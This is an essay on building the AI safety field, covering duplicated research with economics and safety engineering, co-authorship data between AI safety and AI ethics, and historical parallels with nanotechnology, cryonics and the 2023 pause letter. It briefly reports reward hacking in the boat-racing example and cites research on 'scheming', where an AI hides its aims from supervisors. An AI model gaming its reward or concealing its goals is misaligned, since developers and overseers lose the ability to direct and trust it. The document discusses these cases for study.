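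When supporters stop mentioning effective altruism, their colleagues lose their most likely introduction to it, so this may matter more for field-building than the public's opinion. Some of these supporters may have been too pessimistic about what outsiders thought. When the movement's university organisers were asked in May 2023 how worried they were about their group's image on campus, only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect from it.

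The follow-up also showed how unreliable memory can be. Some people had answered both surveys, so Rethink Priorities could compare what they remembered with what they had said at the time. Shortly after the collapse, they rated their satisfaction at 7.4 on average, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. They may have been thinking of a slightly later period, when more details had come out, or their later disappointment may have affected their memory. The 0.54-point fall also depends on memory, though over weeks instead of a year.

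Any survey that asks people what put them off AI safety has the same weakness, which is that respondents can be wrong about the cause. Two years after the workshop, the tort professor might sincerely blame the speaker who relied on a film plot for a view she already held before the workshop.

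## Publication records and the problem of duplicated work

A paper's authors and references don't change after publication, so anyone can check, without relying on memory, whether a group cited the older work on its subject. But people use "duplication" to mean three different things, only one of which is plainly wasteful.

Duplicated work is wasteful when people redo it out of ignorance, like the group that spent six months reinventing strict liability and then presented it to people who teach it. Replication is deliberate. The Dutch psychologists who repeated McGuire's inoculation experiment knew exactly what he had done and wanted to see whether the result still held. Translation takes a known result into a new setting, and checking which of its assumptions still hold there is new work, even if economists or lawyers already know the result.

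### Rewards and contracts

Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning give it a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and the system learns to do whatever scores well. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the points it earned. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race. The reward was misspecified, meaning it differed from what the developers wanted.

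Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar problem for decades. An ideal contract between a person (the principal) and someone they hire (the agent) would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance, but nobody can write such a contract. A farmer who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 probably doesn't mean to promise them even if a hurricane destroys the crop, but the contract doesn't mention hurricanes. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) treat a reward function as an incomplete contract of this kind. One worked in computer science and the other in law and economics. The table simplifies their main parallels.

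| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every circumstance | Developers cannot foresee every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering is costly |
| A court could not verify some facts | No known technique can teach some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Developers plan to revise the reward |
| A court will settle what the contract left out | Some third party will settle what the reward left out |

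They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so developers should look for the best imperfect reward instead of treating each failure as a slip. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that shaped the field's early technical agenda, had already made part of this argument, observing that nobody can list everything a robot should avoid. Repeating that observation wasted little effort, and economists could add a large body of work on what to do next.

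Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, a weaker incentive for the measurable tasks can be better. Suppose a teacher has ten spare hours a week. An hour of test practice is worth 1 to her pupils and an hour of creative problem-solving is worth 2, but the school can measure only test scores. If it pays her by test scores, she spends all ten hours on test practice, which is worth 10. If it pays a fixed salary and she divides her time equally, the total is 15. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward a car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for making room for other drivers, so a developer may need to reward speed less than it could.

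The fixed salary carries over less well. The teacher goes on teaching because she likes her pupils or cares about her reputation. A system that learns only from rewards won't learn to do one thing rather than another if it receives the same reward whatever it does. A developer can reduce the reward for speed but has to replace it with something else.

The most original part of the paper comes from law. A robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room will knock over a vase that later appears in its path, because its reward does not account for vases. A human mover whose contract covers only boxes will still walk around the vase. Courts and customs add unwritten obligations, called implied terms, to her contract, and the mover knows that she could have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that predict whether a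 community would condemn an action and count that against the action. They do not want developers to hard-code a list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, people may not mind a broken vase if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, unless the vase is sacred to the patients.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out differences between human contracts and AI reward functions. People bargain over contracts, and one side may hide what it knows to get better terms, but a developer and a machine do not negotiate over a reward function. Human agents also have their own aims, whereas the developer sets the machine's. This difference is smaller than it looks, since a system with a misspecified reward is in effect pursuing a different aim from its developer's. Penalties are a harder problem, because damages and dismissal work on people only if they mind them,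 and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such outside penalties would be difficult to apply to machines. They propose something like guilt instead, a loss that the system assigns to actions it expects people to condemn. But developers would have to specify or train that too, so it could go wrong just as any other reward could.

They acknowledge that some of the other parallels are speculative. In one economic model, an agent puts less effort into learning about a situation if the principal knows enough to overrule it, so the principal can gain by staying ignorant. That might matter for an AI system advanced enough to reason about what its supervisors know, and it suggests a possible drawback to close human oversight.

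This is an example of useful work on an adjacent field's ideas because it cites the older results, considers each one and rejects those that don't fit. It needed someone who knew contract theory well, which would have taken a computer scientist years to learn alone.

### Safety engineering

The same question arises with engineers who have spent decades preventing accidents in aircraft, power stations and hospitals. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) point out that researchers in control theory, computer security and safety assurance had already begun to work on the dangers of AI. They complain that few studies had compared the field's list of problems with real deployments and disasters.

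Dobbe's chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) introduces the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. This tradition treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and the institutions around them. A hospital might install an accurate diagnostic model and still harm patients because tired staff have learned to dismiss its warnings, and testing the model alone would not reveal this. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that most AI safety research still tries to improve models, or audits and documents them without considering how this leads to safer outcomes. It recommends senior safety staff, rewards for habitual critics, and serious self-examination after near misses.

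If these critics are right, most of the loss comes from existing methods going unused rather than from duplicated work. A company that has never heard of near-miss reporting is unlikely to spend years reinventing it and will probably go without. This neglect may do more harm than repeated work, and it is hard to detect in publication records because there is no second paper to compare with the first.

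### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the largest study of contact between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831 papers. They then used a language model to pick out, from titles and abstracts, 6,442 papers whose main subject was safety or ethics. Two people checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with more than 90 per cent of them.

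Roytburg and Miller classified each paper by its keywords. About 45 per cent matched only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms and 9 per cent both. They classified authors in the same way and linked any two who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. Of the links they counted, 83.1 per cent joined two people from the same field. If the same people had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been about half.

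That is a real separation, but the headline figure leaves out a large group. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were "mixed", with keywords from both fields. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent went to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. So for every link between the fields there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, which means 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83.1 per cent, were within a field. This calculation works only if no link involves a mixed author, so it must either have excluded these people or assigned them to one side. Some of them may have done little more than use the word "transparency" in a safety paper, but a study of how far apart two fields are should still cover in some detail the half of its regular authors who have some connection with both.

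Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors would connect.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

People from different fields were the hardest to connect through chains of up to three links. With up to five links, an ethics researcher was slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers are evidently only loosely connected to each other, which accounts for some of the distance that the study attributes to a schism.

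It also concludes that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the figure was still 53 per cent. Removing the best-connected authors also did similar damage to the real and shuffled networks. Most of this dependence therefore comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors, which would be true however the authors were labelled.

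### From separation to duplication

Co-authors tell each other what to read, so two fields that work on the same problem but share few authors are more likely to solve it without each other's help. The 83 per cent figure is therefore a reason to suspect duplication, but it is not proof, because co-authorship records only the closest kind of contact. A safety researcher can use an ethics paper without meeting its author, and Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social separation and not a lack of shared ideas. Two fields with different problems would also share few authors, without duplicating any work.

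Citations are a better guide to what a researcher has read, but an imperfect one. A researcher may know of work without citing it, or may cite a paper they haven't read after finding its title in someone else's reference list.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found considerable overlap in concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. It also confirmed that ethics papers focus more on present harms and safety papers more on future risks. The paper warns that when the two groups merely coexist, one can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them. This is plausible, but the paper does not count any cases, and the titles and abstracts it analysed do not show who cited whom.

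Papers are also hard to sort into fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from the complete proceedings of two conferences, including the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The paper on incomplete contracts appeared at that conference in 2019, according to the references in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025). Their dataset therefore counts it as an ethics paper, although it addresses a central problem of AI safety and is one of the better examples of connecting such a problem to an older discipline. Roytburg and Miller's dataset omits it because their records begin in 2020.

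Measuring duplication directly would require examining results instead of authors. Researchers could take a random sample of fifty safety papers, ask specialists in the nearest older field whether each main result was already known, and check whether the paper cited the earlier work. They would then need to ask the authors what they had known at the time. This would take a few months and give the field its first estimate of how much effort it wastes. It would also show which disciplines the field most often overlooks, which would be more useful to someone planning a workshop.

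### How newcomers learn what to read

The co-authorship figures don't show why researchers stay apart. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, based on a qualitative study of the field's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into a single community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Large donations contributed to this. In 2022, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid for many organisations, research projects and individuals in the community, which carried on after the fund collapsed.

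Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers that forum members post. Each step is sensible, but the same community supplies her friends, her career plan and her reading list. If nobody in that community mentions contract theory, she is unlikely to come across it.

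This shows how a capable newcomer could miss older work, but not how often that happens. Other disciplines also train, fund and hire people who share their assumptions, and an economics student may finish a degree without reading any computer science. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth rather than examine parallel ones closely, so their study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed.

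### The costs of avoiding peer review

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field's insularity is risky. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses in the article that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The article describes researchers who publish on forums or as preprints without waiting for peer review, and who often share funders, offices and homes. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons such researchers had given him for avoiding academic venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

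The article's clearest complaint about duplication concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle human language, say that newcomers to the subject ignore mainstream venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The article does not list these methods, and the complaint comes from people whose work the newcomers failed to cite, though they are also the people best placed to notice the duplication.

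Researchers can repeat old mistakes as well as old results. Transformer cites a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people supervising it. The paper warns that those who study scheming may be repeating the errors of scientists who tried to teach apes language about 50 years ago. Those scientists badly wanted a particular result, and the paper suggests that a small group with strong beliefs about AI could likewise read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The paper takes scheming seriously and calls for stricter evidence of it.

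Avoiding review also makes the field somewhat less credible. Krueger has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to conclude that its members are confident and ignorant. An academic who believes this may then overlook good work on the site, as the tort professor overlooked the careful paper.

The main argument against peer review is that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in a field that changes so quickly. Reviews are also often poor. So many overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to review papers that the ICML conference has publicly condemned the practice.

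Peer review would also be less effective at preventing duplication of work from distant fields. A reviewer at a machine learning conference may well recognise a method from natural language processing, but is much less likely to recognise a theorem about employment contracts or a doctrine of tort law. For these fields, a group would do better to send a draft to one economist or lawyer, which takes a week and does not require submitting to a conference.

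### The reply from history

The best defence of the separate community is that its researchers long had nowhere else to go. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. According to Transformer, the field worked almost alone for close to a decade, and federal agencies still have little interest in funding alignment research. If those researchers had waited for universities to accept the subject, much of their work would probably not have happened, which would have been much worse than some repeated effort.

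The argument that academics won't listen to safety researchers is convincing about the field's origins but less convincing today. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Researchers can still object that academic venues are slow, but lack of interest is hardly a reason to avoid them now.

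The dismissal also doesn't explain why safety researchers would overlook older results. Academics' contempt can keep someone from getting a job or publishing a paper, but that person can still read published work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theorem has been available to anyone since 1991, and researchers could use it whether or not economists believed in superintelligence. Contempt does make it harder to learn which theorem to look for, because that usually takes a conversation with someone in the relevant field.

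### Who counts as a safety researcher

The amount of duplicated work also depends on how the field is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a simple definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many safety researchers would agree with this if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice they often treat the field as being about catastrophes from future systems, and so leave out work on bias, privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power. A field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, who gets grants and whom officials consult as experts. Researchers whose work is left out may never be invited to events where others would have learned of it.

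A review of the literature supports part of their case. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed up the references of 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour. Only some papers in the smallest group discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting AI safety as a project about extinction excludes people who work on it for other reasons, misleads the public, and may turn those who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general.

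Their method favoured this result. They searched for papers on AI containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common term in statistics for methods that cope with bad data. Many people who wrote such papers may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. The review also left out LessWrong and similar forums, and included only the preprints it found through other papers' references, so it missed much of the work on existential risk. The review shows that a large body of technical work fits a broad definition of AI safety, but not what most people who use the name are working on.

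Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also observe that much of this work "mirrors" older safety engineering, for example in its use of formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification). They take this as a sign that AI safety grew naturally out of the older field. But two groups that solved the same problem separately would also produce similar work, so the resemblance alone doesn't show whether AI safety researchers built on the earlier work or repeated it.

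Some would like the field to reconnect with safety engineering. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that many technical projects belong to that tradition, but they object to defining the whole field by it because this would exclude other projects that also aim to reduce harm. Such a definition could therefore exclude people from other neighbouring professions.

The broad definition also has a drawback. People who worry mainly about extinction need a name for their work, and if "AI safety" covers everything from biased hiring software to human extinction, the term is less useful to a newcomer deciding what to read. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would answer that each project should compete for attention on its merits. That is reasonable for a funder with time to assess every proposal, but a student choosing her first ten papers has to rely on labels chosen by people already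 in the field.

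## Historical comparison with nanotechnology and cryonics

A loss of reputation can take decades to show, so we need to look at older fields to study its effects. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) read or skimmed more than fifty histories for *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), partly to find precedents for research on AI risk. His main finding is that funders have tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, and that these often work.

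Two of his fields hardly grew, however. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology proposed tiny machines, called assemblers, that would build objects by bonding atoms together precisely. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of both sought public attention before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in the most closely related fields, who then tried to keep them out. He is "very uncertain" that this slowed either field, since doubts about whether the ideas could work might fully explain the lack of growth.

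### Drexler's book and the chemists

Most people first encountered the idea of assemblers in K. Eric Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986). *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) summarises the book's promises as manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality, and the settlement of the solar system. Drexler also warned in the book that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. He had published a technical paper in 1981, before the book, but did not publish his detailed technical case, *Nanosystems*, until 1992.

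The book also attracted scientists. The chemist Richard Smalley, who later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new family of carbon molecules, read it in 1991 and said it started his own journey in nanotechnology. He became a leading advocate of a national research programme that did not include assemblers.

Public alarm grew after the computer scientist Bill Joy published a gloomy essay in *Wired* in April 2000. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. Smalley worried that talk of such dangers would reduce public support for nanotechnology, and in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible. He reasoned that a machine that placed atoms one at a time would need many "fingers" to control them. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and would stick to whatever they picked up.

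Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that an assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley answered that known enzymes work only in water, where nobody can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler then explained that his factories would contain no enzymes. Tiny conveyors would hold two molecules in the right position to react and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley objected that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that Drexler had never shown that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

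Smalley's objection about fingers did not apply to Drexler's proposal, but his last objection was serious, and Drexler could answer it only with theory and calculations. Drexler asked twice for an independent scientific review. In his final letter, Smalley instead accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". Smalley had just read thirty school essays on nanotechnology, and most of the pupils were deeply worried about self-replicating robots.

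*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange on 1 December 2003. Two days later, President George W. Bush signed an act allocating $3.7 billion to nanotechnology. According to the journalist Ed Regis, whom Muehlhauser quotes, none of it was set aside for molecular manufacturing, and most went to new materials made by variations on ordinary chemistry. Drexler had introduced the word "nanotechnology" to describe assemblers, but so many people were using it for other work that he had renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing".

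### What caused the exclusion

The letters are good evidence that public alarm gave Smalley a reason to attack assemblers, because he says so in them. But alarm can't have started the hostility, because a *Scientific American* writer had published a highly critical article on Drexler in 1996, four years before Joy's essay.

The printed debate can't have determined where the money went either, since Congress had already passed the bill. Muehlhauser writes that Bush created the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003, which makes it look more closely connected to the debate than it was. The initiative dates from 2000, and the National Science Foundation had run a programme for nanoscale research since 1991. Smalley's earlier lobbying may have mattered more, but the letters don't show how much.

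The claim that the popular book harmed the field is a later interpretation, and some historians of nanotechnology come close to the opposite view. Granqvist and Laurila, who studied the American field from 1986 to 2005, find that popular movements made people receptive to the new science by telling stories about it. They add that scientists who took advantage of these stories left their work more open to outside interference. An article in The New Atlantis (2004), sympathetic to Drexler, claims that politicians thought they were paying for his vision. If so, the book helped raise money that other people spent. The publicity was good for nanotechnology as a whole but may have hurt Drexler's part of it.

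Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that science magazines helped reduce the dispute from a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing camps. A reader of the 2003 letters could easily conclude that assemblers were either inevitable or absurd, although a chemist might reasonably have thought that only some of Drexler's proposed reactions would work.

### Cryonics and the Society for Cryobiology

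Cryonics also began with a popular book, Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). Scientists in the closest field, cryobiology, study how cold affects living things and try to preserve cells and organs. Muehlhauser's description of how cryobiologists excluded cryonicists comes mostly from Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991). Darwin was a prominent cryonicist who calls himself one of the "generals" in the conflict and warns readers about his bias. He also quotes letters, minutes and rules, which are better evidence than his opinions.

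By his account, relations were fairly friendly for several years after the book appeared. In 1968 a New York group had no warning before it had to freeze its first patient, and a member recalls that the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe gave helpful advice by telephone. Rowe later became one of the sternest critics of cryonics and liked to compare revival to turning hamburger back into a cow. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, accepted a grant from the group and wrote a column for its newsletter. In March 1969 he and four colleagues were on a cryonics advisory council, but within about a year other cryobiologists had pressed all five to resign.

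Darwin also says that cryonicists replied mildly to criticism until the mid-1970s and became aggressive only in the 1980s. Darwin is a cryonicist, so we might expect him to say this. But if he is right, cryonicists' disparagement, which Muehlhauser lists as a possible cause of the hostility, was largely a response to it.

In September 1982, members of the Society for Cryobiology approved a new bylaw by what Darwin calls an overwhelming majority. It allowed the governors, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse, suspend or expel anyone who practised or promoted "freezing deceased persons in anticipation of their reanimation". The text of the bylaws confirms that the ban was not automatic. Darwin does not name anyone expelled under it.

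The society also restricted what cryonicists could publish. In 1985 its board voted, with ten in favour and one abstention, not to print two research abstracts from cryonicists because publication would be "detrimental to the Society". According to Darwin, the research was on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, and had nothing to do with freezing the dead. One of his weaker charges, based on the word of an unnamed manager, is that the society's president threatened to organise a boycott of the company that made storage vessels for frozen bodies.

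The cryobiologist Peter Mazur stated the motive most clearly, in a letter to the society's lawyer less than a year after the 1985 meeting. He thought cryonics had no scientific validity, disliked the press attention, and objected to cryonicists charging clients. He feared that any association with them would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive members away from the society. He admitted that some of the work he wanted to keep out was scientifically adequate.

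Darwin adds that cryonicists had little to offer in return. In 1974 one cryobiologist proposed a research project to them, but they could not afford it. Several others said they would stop objecting if cryonicists gave up freezing people and paid for basic research instead. Patients with spinal injuries also wanted a cure that many doctors thought impossible, but they raised money for research, and the few scientists in the field gladly took it.

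The effects on research and recruitment are harder to establish. Darwin describes an organ researcher whose supervisor threatened to dismiss him in 1981 over his links with cryonics, and who was already hiding his cryonics bracelet by wearing it on his ankle. Darwin also says that bright young people interested in cryonics chose other careers, and that cryobiology lost their talent and money from wealthy supporters. This is plausible, but he does not count these people or estimate the money. Cryobiologists may have gained as much as they lost by distancing themselves from cryonics.

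The society removed the bylaw in December 2017, 35 years after adopting it. In its 2018 statement, the society treats cryonics as a personal choice but still calls it "an act of speculation or hope, not science". An early decision that becomes locked in can therefore affect a field's neighbours as well as the field itself.

### How bioethics won acceptance

Bioethics took shape in the United States in the late 1960s and 1970s, when heart transplants and research scandals raised moral questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, and theologians, philosophers and lawyers took them up. Doctors disliked this as much as chemists disliked assemblers. At a Senate hearing in 1968, the surgeon Christiaan Barnard, who had recently performed the first human heart transplant, said that an outside ethics commission would be "an insult to your doctors". His former teacher could not see how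 philosophers or theologians would help.

The doctors' objections had little effect. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics, and many teachers used a textbook by two bioethicists because doctors had not written an alternative. Muehlhauser estimates that foundations and other early funders achieved this with only $10 million to $20 million, though he thinks they were lucky. People still argue about whether the change was good.

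American bioethicists had an opportunity that Drexler and Ettinger lacked, because the American Medical Association had left questions of medical ethics to each doctor's conscience since 1903. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional societies kept making authoritative decisions about medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. Europe and the United States differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the lack of an established authority mattered more than the bioethicists' skill.

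Nanotechnology's proponents needed chemists to build assemblers, and cryonicists needed cryobiologists to find out how to freeze a brain without ruining it. Bioethicists, however, could do without doctors' approval because government commissions, courts and medical schools wanted their advice. When the requests came, two new research centres already had full-time scholars and a journal, and could offer training and a library. Some of this was foresight, but it also helped that a philosopher could write a useful chapter on consent without anyone first proving that a new kind of machine would work.

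Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, is closer to the workshop for law professors. Its early scholars were impolite. One later dean recalled colleagues who spent six weeks on family law and then wrote that everything everyone said about it was wrong. But they gave lawyers new arguments to use and publish. The legal scholar Henry Manne also taught economics to law professors in seminars lasting several weeks, and a similar programme had reached 40 per cent of federal judges by 1990. According to the political scientist Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser follows, participants came because the seminars were intellectually stimulating, and the valuable professional networks that grew out of them were a by-product.

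### How well the comparison fits AI safety

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk in 2016, and he already knew which fields had failed when he looked for explanations. Any two failures will have some features in common, and the features he found in cryonics and nanotechnology also appear in the fields he counted as successes. *Reader's Digest* brought Friedrich Hayek's case for free markets to a mass audience in 1945, decades before those ideas dominated economic policy. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* sold millions of copies and drew many of today's animal advocates into the movement. Publicity may have suited these political movements better because they needed supporters more than laboratory results, but they show that a field can succeed after an early popular book.

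The scientific objections may also have been right. Nobody has built the assembler that Drexler described or revived a frozen person. If neither is possible, more tactful outreach would have won these fields support without producing results, and the scientists who kept them out saved money for better research. The lack of results doesn't prove that either is impossible, because few people have had the money to try. But since the objections may have been right, we cannot use the slow growth of either field to measure the harm done by bad outreach.

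AI safety is in a much stronger position with computer scientists. Researchers can train a system, watch it pursue the wrong goal and publish the result, whereas Drexler had only calculations. Most AI experts in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The field's largest funder also commits far more in a year than the early funders of bioethics spent in a decade, before adjusting for inflation. So computer scientists are unlikely to treat safety researchers as cryobiologists treated cryonicists in 1982.

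Nanotechnology and cryonics are a better guide to fields where AI safety has less standing, and to claims about systems far more capable than any that exist. In those cases, Mazur's letter suggests asking what members of the other profession could lose by being seen with AI safety researchers. A tenured professor of tort law can attend a strange workshop out of curiosity, but a younger colleague may worry that attending would hurt her chances of promotion. Before sending invitations, the organisers could ask a few junior academics whether they would list the event on their CVs.

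## Case report from ethics: the 2023 pause letter and after

AI ethics is the field closest to AI safety, as cryobiology was to cryonics, and the two were already on poor terms by 2022. That year Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. He had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but in November he told an audience that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the joke exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

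Besides discrimination and surveillance, ethics researchers studied deepfakes, copyright and the energy used in training. Safety researchers mostly asked what would happen once AI could compete with humanity for control. But the two groups' technical problems overlapped. Roytburg and Miller found that the groups seldom write papers together, but they point out that "transparency" in ethics and "interpretability" in safety both deal with models whose workings nobody can see. "Accountability" and "scalable oversight" both deal with reliable human supervision.

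The quarrel was mainly over attention and money. Ethicists complained that talk of extinction used up both, while some on the safety side doubted that the ethicists' recommendations were workable. A commenter on *Thoughts On Expanding the AI Safety Community* blames a "scarcity mindset", the assumption that any gain for one cause is a loss for the other. Häggström, who places himself on the safety side, expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethicists. This may be because many of the complaints date from 2023, when safety concerns were getting the headlines and people on the safety side had little to complain about.

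### The letter and its first footnote

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a think tank that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found (Fortune, 2023). Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and released six days later, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. FLI also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

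The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. More than 1,800 people had signed by 31 March, and the list has since grown to 31,810.

The letter opened with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". A footnote cited twelve works in support, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title compares language models to parrots because they produce fluent text without understanding it, and the paper warned that people would mistake such text for the work of a mind. Bender and her colleagues think human-competitive AI is imaginary, but FLI cited their paper to support a claim about its risks.

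### The critics' case

The four replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with parts of the letter, including its support for watermarking and its view that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters, and said they had proposed some of FLI's recommendations in 2021.

Their main objection was that imaginary dangers distract from real ones. They argued that while the public worries about powerful digital minds, companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build products that enrich a few owners, synthetic media spread, and power becomes more concentrated. They blamed longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously, for leading people to overlook these harms. They also claimed that the letter addressed none of them. That was overstated, because FLI had asked in the letter whether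 machines should flood our information channels with propaganda. But FLI had not mentioned discrimination or the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what chatbots produce.

They also objected to FLI's language. People who believe that a chatbot has a mind may trust its answers too readily, or blame it for actions its makers should answer for. A warning that a product is too intelligent to control also advertises the product and flatters the company that makes it. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted a view of AI "that benefits the supporters of FLI".

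The four also rejected the idea that the only choice was how fast to go. They thought the race came from decisions companies made for profit, which laws could change. A six-month pause would not by itself have secured the changes they wanted. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, label synthetic media and answer for what their products do. They also wanted gig workers, artists and immigrants under digital surveillance to have a say, and thought that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not decide for them.

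Reuters found one more cited researcher who objected, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, but for a different reason. She had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could already worsen existential dangers by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She thought the danger was real but did not depend on AI reaching human-level intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter. Between them, the four objectors Reuters named had co-written two of the twelve works the letter cited.

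### The safety side's answer

Tegmark told Reuters that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence that cited them, not the whole letter. This is a poor defence for citing "Stochastic Parrots", because the sentence contained a phrase that its authors reject.

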